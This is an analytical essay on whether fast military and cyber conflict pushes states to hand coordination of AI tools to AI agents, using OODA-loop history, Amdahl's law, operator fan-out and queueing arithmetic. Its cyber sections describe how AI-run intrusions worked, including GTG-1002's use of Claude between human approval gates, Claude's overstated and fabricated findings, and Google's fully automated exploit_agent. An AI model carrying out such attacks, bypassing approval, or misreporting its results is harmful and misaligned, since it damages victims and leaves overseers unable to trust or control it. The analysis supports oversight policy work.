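# Does machine-speed conflict force states to let AI coordinate their AI tools?

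## The argument that fast conflict forces states to automate coordination

Militaries and security agencies run a growing number of AI systems that each do one job, such as flagging an intrusion, classifying a radar signal or drafting a plan, and people decide how to combine the results. For about ten years, some American defence writers have argued that fast conflict will end this arrangement. They say a state that relies on people to pass results from one system to the next will lose to a state that has automated this step, so every serious military will have to automate it too. Taken one step further, the argument implies that an AI system will decide how to combine the results, turning a collection of single-purpose systems into one general-purpose agent.

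A team defending a government network might use three tools. The first detects strange traffic in five seconds, the second takes twenty seconds to identify the software flaw the intruder used, and the third writes a repair in thirty. An analyst checks each of the first two results before passing it to the next tool, then checks the repair before it is installed. If each check takes ten minutes, the whole response takes about 31 minutes, of which the tools account for 55 seconds. Doing the analyst's part instantly would save half an hour, while doubling the tools' speed would save less than half a minute.

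Those numbers are invented, but real AI tools work this way. An opinion article on the events of 2026, published in the US national security outlet The Cipher Brief, describes tools that find a flaw in a codebase, propose a fix and then wait for a person to review it. The article also cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack that uses it. The tracker's average fell to a month in 2025 and to a day in 2026.

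But the analyst in the example both carries results from tool to tool, which a few lines of code could do, and judges whether the diagnosis is right and whether the repair will break something important, which is much harder to write down as rules. Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating these two jobs as one.

### Tools, agents and the person in between

A tool, or Tool AI, is an AI system that answers questions, makes predictions or performs one bounded task, and leaves people to decide what to do next. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. A general agent can do this for many kinds of goals across domains, including in situations its builders did not foresee. A state's or organisation's tool portfolio is all the AI tools it can use. The coordinator is whoever or whatever decides which tool to run, when to run it, what input to give it and what to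 do with its output.

In the network example, the analyst coordinates the tools. A script that always runs the three tools in the same order could replace the analyst and work faster, but it wouldn't be an agent in any interesting sense. An AI system would be an agent if it had the goal "keep intruders out" and could choose its own sequence of tools. To count as a general agent, it would also have to handle quite different work, such as rerouting a supply convoy after a kind of attack nobody had planned for.

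Defence writers usually sort such systems by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* gives an example of each. A person is in the loop when the machine's output goes to someone who decides, as in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme in which software picks out targets in drone footage for human decision-makers. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself within set limits but someone can step in or abort. The example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that in its autonomous mode picks targets by radar, assesses the threat and fires. A person is out of the loop when the machine carries out the whole process without human intervention. The example is LOCUST, a drone swarm that human operators would struggle to control directly.

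These labels describe a person's relation to one decision, and any real system contains many decisions, so whether there is a human in the loop depends on which decision is meant. In Breaking Defense's *People, Not Tech* (2016), Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave the example of a car that brakes by itself to avoid a collision. The driver runs the trip but is out of the loop for the few seconds in which the car brakes.

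Official language doesn't settle the question either. The governing US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator is supervising it (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The department asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard than a person approving each shot. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan still complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The department had already made an allowance for speed in the 2012 version of the directive, which let supervised weapons defend bases and vehicles against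 "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they did not select humans as targets.

### Boyd's decision cycle

The idea that speed itself wins comes mostly from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who retired in 1975 and then spent years developing briefing slides on why some sides win. Boyd described a contest as two decision cycles running against each other. Each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts, then starts again. The cycle is usually called the OODA loop, after the initials of its four steps.

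Boyd (2018), in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, starts from air combat. A fighter that can gain and lose energy more quickly than its opponent, while turning inside it, can force an attacker to overshoot. Boyd generalised from this that a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle. The benefit is mainly psychological. By the time the slower side understands what is happening, the situation has changed and its response no longer fits. It overreacts to some things and underreacts to others, and its organisation slides into what Boyd called "confusion and disorder". The network analyst faces the same problem when an intruder changes method every minute, because a 31-minute response repairs a hole that the intruder stopped using half an hour earlier.

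Later users tend to drop two parts of this. One is that the advantage is relative. Boyd wanted commanders to compress their own time and also to stretch out the adversary's, by clouding what the other side could see and impeding what it could do. A state that is losing on tempo can therefore try to slow its rival down, and doesn't have to automate anything to do it. The other is the "orient" step. An article from INFORMS (2010), the operations research society, complains that people often reduce Boyd to "the shorter OODA loop always wins", and adds that Boyd abhorred oversimplification. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) spells out the danger: if the information is poor, or the interpretation of it is flawed, faster processing may only bring on the wrong decision sooner. (Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA Loop*, builds a critique of military AI on this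 same step.)

### From Boyd to hyperwar

In the February 2016 interview with Breaking Defense, Work named three kinds of fight that people would have to leave to machines: missile defence, electronic warfare (the contest over radio and radar signals) and cyber. These would run at machine speed, too fast for a person to read one step and respond before the next. Work wanted commanders to set limits in advance on how much the machine could do on its own. This is pre-delegation, or giving permission beforehand for a defined action under defined conditions. Work noted that the Navy already did this with Aegis, a ship's combat system that in a heavy raid can choose which threats to engage, with what, and how many missiles to fire. Almost everywhere else, Work expected people to decide with a computer's help.

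In January 2017, The Cipher Brief published a much more sweeping forecast, *Future Warfare Will Not Allow Meaningful Human Control*, which Maxey's *Swarming the Battlefield* attributes to a contributor named Wise. It predicts that weapons will have to act so fast between spotting a target and striking it that on-board software will make the decision. A commander could not keep pace with hundreds or thousands of platforms all sending and needing intelligence at once. Enemies would also attack the radio links, forcing the cut-off machines to coordinate among themselves. Wise presents this as what Work "will tell you", but it goes well beyond what Work had told Breaking Defense a year earlier. In that interview, Work rejected the idea that the Pentagon's strategy was about AI and autonomy and said that its aim was "to make the human better".

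The same year, John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, gave the word "hyperwar" its present meaning. In the Second World War, it had referred to the conflict's global reach. Allen and Husain's book extract, *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, redefines it as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that a cycle takes next to no time. People would give broad instructions, and machines would make thousands of individual decisions without further input.

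Husain was selling AI when he predicted that armies would need it, which is a reason to discount the prediction. But he also set limits on it that retellings often omit. In an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), he left the decision to start a war to people, expected a human to keep pulling the trigger in low-intensity conflict, and warned that giving up too much human control too soon would put safety at risk.

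The technology has changed since then. The 2026 Cipher Brief article points out that a few years ago there was little choice but to keep a person in the loop of a cyber operation, because no machine could carry out the whole operation. Some now can, and the article cites Anthropic's Mythos preview, a model that finds unknown flaws and exploits them with little or no human input. Automation that was once forecast for the 2020s is now possible, so the question is what to permit.

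### The five premises

No single author sets the whole argument out step by step. Put together from its various versions, it needs five premises.

1. Tempo decides the contest. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, gives the bluntest version: a small force under AI control could "always" outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional one at critical points, because an enemy with a slower loop could not respond. "Always" is doing a lot of work there. The premise is plausible for stopping a missile and much less so for an espionage campaign that lasts a year.

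2. Coordination is the slow step, and the tools are not. The 2026 Cipher Brief author argues that AI can shrink observing and orienting to almost nothing, yet the cycle still runs at human speed for as long as a person sits at "decide". Work took a related view in an interview with JFQ (2017), a US military journal, and called it critical to connect machines through common data standards. But Work wanted those connections so that the human operator could make better-timed decisions, which is a reason to automate the carrying and keep the judging.

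3. People cannot be fast enough or numerous enough. Husain and Allen observe that a person can make only so many decisions before needing rest, while software is cheap to copy. Husain's later article adds an example: divide a battlefield into a grid, work out the balance of forces in every cell, and update it as units move. No commander could follow thousands of such calculations. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, accept that machines will speed up the rest of the cycle but hold that the decision will go on needing a person's judgement and experience. Even they put that person on the loop.

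4. Fixed automation fails against an opponent who adapts, so the coordinator needs general judgement. A fixed playbook, meaning a written sequence of automatic responses that does not change during the contest, is something an enemy can learn and then exploit. Wise comes closest to stating the rest of the premise, with machines that adapt to new situations, threats, targets and "a multitude of tasks" without human help.

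5. Rivalry prevents restraint. Scharre, in *The Terminator Dilemma*, quotes Work asking how the United States would respond if competitors fielded machines that decided faster, "even if they're bad". Maxey is surer, and writes that one country's development of lethal autonomous weapons will undoubtedly force others to follow. David Hanson, a robotics executive, applied the same reasoning to general AI in Breaking Defense (2017): if one country holds back, its adversaries gain an incentive to build it. Work's version is a question, and he may have meant it as one.

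The fourth premise has the least support. Wise asserts it, and the 2026 Cipher Brief article, otherwise the fullest recent statement of the case, offers no argument for it. The premise also has a gap, because a system can adapt without being general. The "learning machines" that Work described in 2016 were supposed to recognise an attack and fight it off within limits that people had set.

### Two conclusions that travel together

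The usual conclusion is that states will hand coordination to AI, and that this will turn their tool portfolios into general agents. This combines two separate claims. The first is that a machine, rather than a person, will decide what happens next, and the second is that only a general system will be able to do the job.

The premises about tempo, slow coordination, human limits and rivalry all support the claim about authority, but they don't specify what kind of system should receive it. A script would satisfy them if it were good enough. The claim about generality depends entirely on the fourth premise. In practice, a system can have either authority or general ability without the other. Aegis in its automatic setting has authority to fire but no general ability. A general AI model that drafted an entire campaign and then waited for a commander's signature would have the ability without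 the authority.

The distinction matters for proposals to limit AI to tools, which appeal because a person always chooses the next step and no machine pursues goals of its own. If both claims are true, the limit will fail first where states fear each other most, perhaps without anyone setting out to build an agent. Each component could pass inspection as a tool while the software connecting them became an agent, quite possibly inside a classified programme. (The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that tools tend to become agents even without the pressure of war.) If only the claim about authority is true, the limit is more likely to hold. States would need rules on what they may pre-delegate, to which narrow systems, and for how long, but they could still ban general agents.

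Limiting states to AI tools can fail even if every state complies on paper. The 2026 Cipher Brief article describes reviewers who lack the time or skill to check what the machine proposes, and so sign it off. A portfolio with such a reviewer at its centre still counts as a set of tools under the definition, because a human formally chooses each next step, but in practice the machine makes the choice.

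## How to tell whether human approval is the slow step

Two of the five premises can be checked by measuring times. One is that coordination is slower than the tools, and the other is that people can't be fast enough or numerous enough to coordinate them. Whether each premise holds depends on the particular cycle, and sometimes on which shift is on duty, so neither is true or false of modern war in general. Anyone who has the timings can check a given case with simple arithmetic.

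1. List everything that happens between the first observation and the moment the response takes effect, including dull items such as copying a file or restarting a server.
2. Time each item. Keep the slow cases as well as the typical ones, and log the time a person spends carrying results separately from the time spent judging them, because a script can take over the carrying.
3. Add the wait before a person starts work, whether the cause is a queue, a night's sleep, a shift handover or a call to a lawyer.
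4. Compare the total with the time budget, which is the time within which the response must take effect to be of use. The opponent usually sets it.

In the network example, the response took about 31 minutes, and the tools took 55 seconds of that. If the intruder needs two hours to reach anything valuable, 31 minutes is fast enough and the analyst can stay, even though the analyst takes up 97 percent of the cycle. If the intruder needs ten minutes, the defence fails because of the analyst's checks. If the intruder needs thirty seconds, removing the analyst would not save the defence, because the tools alone are too slow. A large human share of the cycle therefore doesn't justify removing the person until someone has also worked out how much time the defence has.

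### What removing one step can gain

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, limits how much a whole process can gain from a faster part. If a step takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Removing the step makes *s* infinite, so the overall speedup is 1 / (1 − *f*). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example in which a step takes 20 percent of the total time. Making that step 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and removing it would raise that to 1.25.

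Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives timings from a real Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which an AI model did most of the hacking. In one example sequence, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The human review took between 1 percent (2 minutes out of 242) and 14 percent (10 out of 70) of the cycle, so removing it would have made the cycle at most 1.17 times faster. In a second example, the model spent two to six hours emptying a database and the review took five to twenty minutes, so the maximum speedup is also 1.17 times.

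Anthropic presents these figures as examples, not as averages over the campaign, so the range is rough. Still, only a large error would change the conclusion. Removing human approval would double the attackers' speed only if the person took as long as the machine.

Human approval can be the slow step in military planning. In a US Air Force experiment covered in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), software wrote ten attack plans in about eight seconds. The article doesn't include how long a person would take to choose among them, but if it took two minutes, the whole cycle would last about 128 seconds. The person would account for 94 percent of that time, and removing the person would make the cycle 16 times faster.

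That factor depends heavily on the assumption that the choice takes two minutes. It falls below 5 if the choice takes 30 seconds and rises to 76 if it takes ten minutes. Two minutes may well be too short, since it leaves twelve seconds for each plan and some of the plans in the experiment had subtle errors.

The same experiment also shows how the slow step can change. Human staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans. With the same two minutes for a person to choose among them, the cycle lasts 18 minutes, and choosing takes 11 percent of it. When software writes the plans, choosing takes 94 percent of the cycle, although the person choosing is no slower than before. The premise that coordination is the slow step can therefore become true of a headquarters just because it bought faster tools.

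The law assumes that steps run in a single line and that each waits for the one before, and both assumptions need checking against any real case. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that real work has branches, and that a faster tool may save no time if its output was already available before a mandatory review. Overlapping the steps can also reduce the delay from human review. In the network example, three analysts could each check one tool's result while the next tool ran. They would finish in about 11 minutes instead of 31 without skipping a check, though a failed early check would waste the work done after it.

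The factor of 16 is an upper limit because it also assumes that a removed step takes no time. In practice, an AI coordinator would replace the person, and it would need time to make choices and distribute work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared the speed of teams of language models with Amdahl's limit. The teams fell well short of it, even on tasks that split cleanly into independent parts allocated in advance.

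### How many operations one person can supervise

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size, but a state may care more about running fifty intrusions at once than about finishing one sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human judgement as the part of a job that extra AI agents can't speed up. It also notes a counterpoint, known as Gustafson's law, that the agents can do more routine jobs in the same time. So a person whose approval barely slows any single operation may still limit how many the state can run.

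Robotics researchers call this limit fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich (2003). Fan-out is based on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to restore its performance.

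fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

In the espionage example, the model's working time can stand in for neglect time and the review time for interaction time. One hour of machine work and ten minutes of review give a fan-out of 7, while four hours of work and two minutes of review give 121. The campaign targeted roughly thirty organisations, so on these figures one to five reviewers could have covered all of them at once, which would not burden a state.

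The figure of 121 is surely too high, because the formula assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and that no two robots need help at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested those assumptions on twelve people, each supervising four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Once an operator had turned to a drone in trouble, fixing the problem took 81.5 seconds on average. A drone waited 35 seconds if the operator was busy with another one. When the operator had failed to notice the problem, the average delay was 264 seconds.

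Adding these waits to the interaction time cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent. The smallest cut came in the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. The study had only twelve participants, three at each level of automation, and Cummings and Mitchell urge caution about applying the results to other settings. If similar cuts applied to the espionage figures, 7 operations would become 2 to 4, and 121 would become 40 to 77.

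Counts from experiments are lower still. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes user studies by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated search robots diminished after about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work that puts the number at eight to twelve. Reading an intrusion report every few hours is a different job from steering robots, so these counts don't rule out a larger number for cyber operations, but they suggest that a formula that gives 121 omits something.

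Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found in three experiments that an operator's capacity depends on how well the way people divide their attention matches what the robots can do alone. Greater autonomy isn't enough by itself. An operator can manage more robots by giving one order to a whole group, but Perkins also found that the operator then sees and steers each member less well. So someone who approves forty intrusions with one click has probably not looked closely at any of them.

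### Queues, nights and lawyers

An operator at the fan-out limit is busy every minute, which would work only if problems arrived at perfectly even intervals. When they arrive unevenly, a queue forms well before the operator reaches that limit.

A reviewer who needs five minutes per case on average can handle 12 cases an hour. The average time from a case's arrival to its completion, in hours, is 1 / (12 − cases arriving per hour). That is 10 minutes at 6 cases an hour, 30 minutes at 10, and two hours at 11.5. At 12, the backlog grows without limit. The review still takes five minutes on average at every arrival rate, so at 10 cases an hour the average case waits 25 minutes before review begins. A log that recorded only the review would leave out that wait.

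Some cases also take much longer than the average. At 10 cases an hour, the average is half an hour, but about one case in seven takes more than an hour, so a defence with a one-hour limit would regularly miss it.

These results assume that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, that review times vary widely around their average, and that one reviewer takes the cases in order. Random arrival is probably too optimistic an assumption for a conflict, because attacks come in bursts and an enemy who knows about the reviewer can send decoys to fill the queue. Reviewers also start to skim at some point rather than let a backlog grow forever. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. This reviewer would reach that level at 8.4 cases an hour.

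The number of reviewers is the easiest thing for a state to change. At 10 cases an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average time to clear a case from 30 minutes to about six, so an apparent human limit may just be a staffing shortage. Hiring stops working at some volume, though. A thousand cases a minute, at five minutes each, would keep 5,000 reviewers busy around the clock, and at that volume the premise that a state can't have enough reviewers looks right.

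Published review times also tend to leave out nights, handovers and legal consultation. In the espionage example, the two to ten minutes cover only an operator reading and approving, although the campaign's sessions spanned several days and operators handed work to one another. Suppose the model finishes an hour's work late in the evening and the report waits eight hours for someone to wake up and review it in ten minutes. Removing the person would make that cycle about nine times faster, compared with 1.17 times if there were no overnight wait. Adding a night shift would make it about eight times faster and keep human approval.

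### Who or what can choose in time

Time budgets fall into rough bands, depending on who or what can make the next choice before the time runs out.

No person can read a result and respond in less than about a second. Large language models, the most obvious candidates for a general coordinator, are mostly too slow as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how long several of them took to start a one-word reply with reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took about 1.3 seconds with an input of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models process) and 17 seconds with 850,000. Reasoning adds to the delay. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, lists 2.27 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at its lowest effort setting. Some models start within a second, but the two fastest in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, Tiny Aya Global at 0.19 seconds and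 Phi-4 Multimodal at 0.44, are small.

Some of that delay comes from the internet connection and the provider's queue, and a military could reduce that part by running the model on its own computers. Faster chips will also shorten the delay. A large model might then make a simple choice in half a second, but that would still be a hundred times too slow for a response due within five milliseconds.

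That leaves fixed logic and narrow controllers, which are automatic systems that adapt within one task, such as choosing a jamming signal. The case for taking people out of the cycle is strongest here, but only these narrow systems can replace them. A general model could write the controller's rules beforehand or adjust them between engagements, but it couldn't make the choices during an engagement.

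When coordination has to happen within seconds to minutes, a general model can do it, but people struggle to. How much time the model saves depends on how long it thinks. The table uses response times from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* to show the effect of putting that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, in place of the person who chose a battle plan in two minutes. The score in the table is Artificial Analysis' general measure of ability.

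| Effort setting | Score | Seconds before the answer starts | Whole planning cycle, in seconds | Speed relative to the 128-second human cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 11 | 11.6 times |
| Medium | 52 | 5.9 | 14 | 9.2 times |
| High | 55 | 36.7 | 45 | 2.9 times |
| Extra high | 55 | 96.5 | 105 | 1.2 times |
| Maximum | 57 | 200.4 | 208 | 0.6 times |

At its maximum setting, the model would be slower than the person it replaced. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but long thinking times are still normal for the highest-ranked models. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* shows 198 seconds for the top one, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. These times come from benchmark questions, and choosing between battle plans might take more or less thought. Still, a state can't currently get both the best available judgement and the sixteenfold gain.

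Multi-step tasks take longer. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra averages 3.1 to 19.2 minutes on the multi-step tasks in its index, depending on the setting, and its leaderboard lists 41.5 minutes for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. A general model that has only a few seconds can therefore pick the next tool but can't investigate first.

Whether a system stays within its time budget also depends on its slowest responses rather than its typical ones. Lai (2026), in *A simple fix for LLM tail latency*, describes an AI system that answers phone calls. Most of the model's replies arrive within 1.5 seconds, but an occasional one takes 10 to 20. If one reply in a hundred is that slow, a call with 25 replies has a 22 percent chance of at least one long silence. A coordinator that makes 25 choices in a cycle would have the same chance of a long delay. Lai reduced the delays by sending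 every request twice and using whichever answer came first. In a test on 50 requests, the slowest complete answer took 3.5 seconds with this method, compared with 9.8 seconds on a faster paid service that received each request once.

When the time available is between a few minutes and an hour, whether people can keep up depends mostly on staffing and on how quickly they notice that a decision is needed. An operator who took the average time for each stage in the drone experiment would need more than six minutes to notice a problem, get to it and fix it. When hours or more are available, people can take part in the cycle if someone is awake and the queue is short.

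A single operation usually contains cycles in several of these bands. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile but hours beforehand to decide whether to put the gun on automatic.

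## Cyber attack and defence: what runs without people and what does not

Cyber, one of the three kinds of fight that Work expected people to leave to machines, got a public trial within months of the 2016 interview. That August, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computers, each programmed by a different team, ran copies of the same software. Each had to find flaws in programs that were new to it, write attacks to prove the flaws were real, and repair its own copies before a rival broke in. The contest lasted just under a hundred rounds of a few minutes each, and nobody could help the machines once it had begun.

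No language model took part. The machines combined fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it) with symbolic execution (working out mathematically which inputs lead to which parts of a program). Code written in advance decided which technique to use on which target and when to install a repair. This code coordinated the tools at machine speed, though it was far from a general agent. This was possible partly because DARPA had built a very simple environment. The contest's operating system offered programs only seven basic functions, and a published formula scored every outcome.

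That formula multiplied a program's security by its availability, and installing a repaired version took the program offline for a round. A machine that patched every hole as soon as it found one could therefore lose to a machine that left a few holes open and kept its services running. People who run real networks face a similar trade-off between patching and uptime.

The winner, a system called Mayhem, then entered the hacking contest for humans held the same week and finished last of fifteen. Today's models are far better hackers than Mayhem was, so the ranking is out of date, but defenders still face a trade-off between repairing a service and keeping it running.

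### A state campaign that kept its approval gates

The best-documented AI-run campaign by a state is the Chinese espionage campaign whose timings were given earlier. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and calls the group behind it GTG-1002. Human approval barely slowed the group, but what people approved matters as much as how long approval took.

Human operators picked the targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's model, Claude, then surveyed the targets' systems with almost no guidance. It needed a person's approval at three main points: before moving from surveying a network to breaking in, before using stolen credentials to reach further systems, and before the group settled which data to take and keep. Between approvals, Claude chose its own steps, and at its busiest it made several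 requests a second.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This figure measures its share of the labour, not of the decisions. A person can choose a government agency as a target in a moment, and that choice can cause a diplomatic crisis. Scanning the agency's servers takes hours but involves few important decisions. Claude was clearly an agent during those hours, but people still decided whom to attack and how far to go.

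The campaign also provides some of the best support for the premise that coordination is the slow step. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Its own engineering went into connecting these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software, and writing code that tracked each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and gathered the results. Anthropic concluded that cyber capability increasingly comes from coordinating widely available tools rather than inventing new ones.

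But in this case, conventional code, Claude and people shared the coordination. The code handled much of the bookkeeping, Claude chose what to do within each phase, and people decided whether to move to the next one. This arrangement did not require a system that could also plan other kinds of military operation, such as a naval blockade.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among roughly thirty targets. Some of the trouble came from Claude, which often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

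At the approval gates in this campaign, people therefore both gave permission and caught mistakes. A group that wanted to remove the people could have dropped the permission step with a line of code, but it would have needed another way to catch mistakes.

### From six hours to no person at all

Attackers have since solved that problem for at least some kinds of attack. In September 2026, Google's threat researchers described an intermediate stage. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an apparently profit-driven attacker broke into one organisation's cloud systems, set up a group of AI agents there, and gave them a prompt and some written playbooks. Building the system and collecting thousands of credentials took under six hours in total. The agents handled errors and changed their internet addresses without waiting for an operator.

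Unlike the fixed playbook in the fourth premise, these left the agents free to repair a failed step and carry on. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers were struck by how quickly and independently the agents had combined familiar techniques.

Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack when it published those findings in September, though accounts differ on what that meant. SiliconANGLE reported that Google had observed no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. CyberInsider reported the narrower claim that Google had observed no pipeline that both discovered and exploited zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. The findings covered the second quarter of the year, so they were already a few months old when published.

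By 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered advice on "highly-automated intrusions". Two and a half weeks later, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that agentic attacks had crossed a significant threshold. It based this on a system that Google named exploit_agent.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack that exploited software patches. When a software maker publishes a patch, the change reveals something about the flaw it fixes. Several AI agents watched for these changes, worked out the flaws, wrote an attack and launched it against systems whose owners hadn't yet installed the patch. Google believes this was the first intrusion carried out without a person at any stage. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google didn't name a group or state.

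The operation ran without a person only after someone had built the system, paid for or stolen the computing power, and supplied the account keys. The stolen data on its server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, and *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports evidence that the operator had a particular interest in them. So a person seems to have set the purpose, and the agents carried out the attacks. Google didn't disclose how many organisations the agents successfully attacked.

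Because exploit_agent started from published patches and didn't discover zero-days, it also fits the narrower version of the September finding. The most alarming numbers in the November report are Google's counts of exploited zero-days: 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI is a plausible cause of the increase, but the counts include zero-days exploited without AI, and August is a single month. The counts are also of little use for judging exploit_agent, whose victims could have protected themselves by installing an update.

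Another of Google's observations helps explain why attackers could do without the checking that GTG-1002 needed. After the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them.

An attacker can automate with a very unreliable AI system, while a defender needs a very reliable one. The quickest way to test an exploit is to use it, and when it fails, the attacker moves on to the next victim. If only one exploit in fifty works, launching 200 of them against unpatched websites still produces about four break-ins. If a defender's AI system writes repairs, and one in fifty breaks the service it is meant to protect, installing 200 of them unchecked causes about four outages, even though that system is right 98 percent of the time, compared with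 2 percent for the attacker's.

Failed attempts leave evidence. Otto's article describes the tools as giving up stealth for speed and leaving noisy forensic traces. That may not matter to a thief who wants any website with an old version of PHP, but it would matter a great deal to a spy who has spent a year getting into one defence ministry, because a single failed attempt could alert the ministry and end the operation. exploit_agent therefore shows that machines can run an intrusion without people, but not that a state would want them to run one that depends on stealth.

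There is less evidence of states running cyber attacks without people than headlines suggest. GTG-1002, which Anthropic attributed to a state, still required human approval for some steps. In September Google reported that a suspected Chinese espionage group had used Gemini, Google's AI model, to try to design an automated attack system, but had got no further than trying to build it. In November Google reported that another China-linked group was working on an automated framework, probably for espionage. States may have better systems that nobody has detected.

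### Old weaknesses at a new speed

Swiss officials confirmed their country's first attacks by AI agents on 24 November 2026. *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, an advisory from the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre, calls the software "Agentic Offensive Frameworks". These agents look for weaknesses, choose an attack tool, evaluate the result and plan the next step. If a defence blocks one method, they try another. Security firms use the same software to test their clients' networks.

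Two days later the centre's director, Florian Schütz, said there had been five confirmed attacks and that the attackers got in four times (Constantin, 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*). Three of the five targets operated critical infrastructure, and two of those attacks succeeded. Schütz reported no major outages, and nobody has established who was responsible. The advisory had stated that every known attack succeeded, and the centre hasn't explained the change.

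The Swiss centre's figure of four successes in five can't be read as a success rate for AI attacks, and it shouldn't be compared with GTG-1002's much lower rate. The centre depended on what organisations reported, and an organisation that repelled an agent may never have noticed. Anthropic could watch the attacker's side of the GTG-1002 campaign, including the failures.

Italy and Britain were seeing similar attacks. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), Italy's national incident response team observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours and adapting their actions within seconds. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some took internet-facing services offline, and others gave attackers a foothold they could use later.

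None of these agencies describes a new kind of attack. The Swiss cases involved software that tries default passwords and known flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the British centre's view that the agents' tools "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. The speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks have changed. The centre attributes the lower cost to freely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

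In the five premises, attackers automate because a slower attacker loses, but attackers can also automate to save money. A criminal who lets agents break into a hundred small companies does it more to save on wages than to outpace a rival attacker. If saving money is reason enough to automate, people will leave the cycle in many operations that never had tight time limits. Even if a treaty removed the pressure of military rivalry, that incentive would remain.

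### How much time the defender has

Attackers determine how quickly defenders must respond, and in some cases that time has become very short. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, publishes an annual review of the break-ins it investigates. In many of them, one criminal group gets in and passes the access to a second, which steals data or demands a ransom. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* puts the median time between the break-in and this hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

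The time one criminal group takes to hand off to another fell from eight hours to 22 seconds because the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the initial break-in. The two groups agreed on the hand-off beforehand, so nobody has to decide anything when it happens, and the faster time isn't evidence of AI coordination.

CrowdStrike, a security company, measures how long criminal intruders take to move from the first machine they control to a second. Its average for 2025 was 29 minutes, and its fastest case took 27 seconds. The network team in the earlier example, with its 31-minute response, would be two minutes too late to catch the average intruder. Overlapping the analysts' checks cut the response to about 11 minutes, which is fast enough for the average intruder but not for the fastest.

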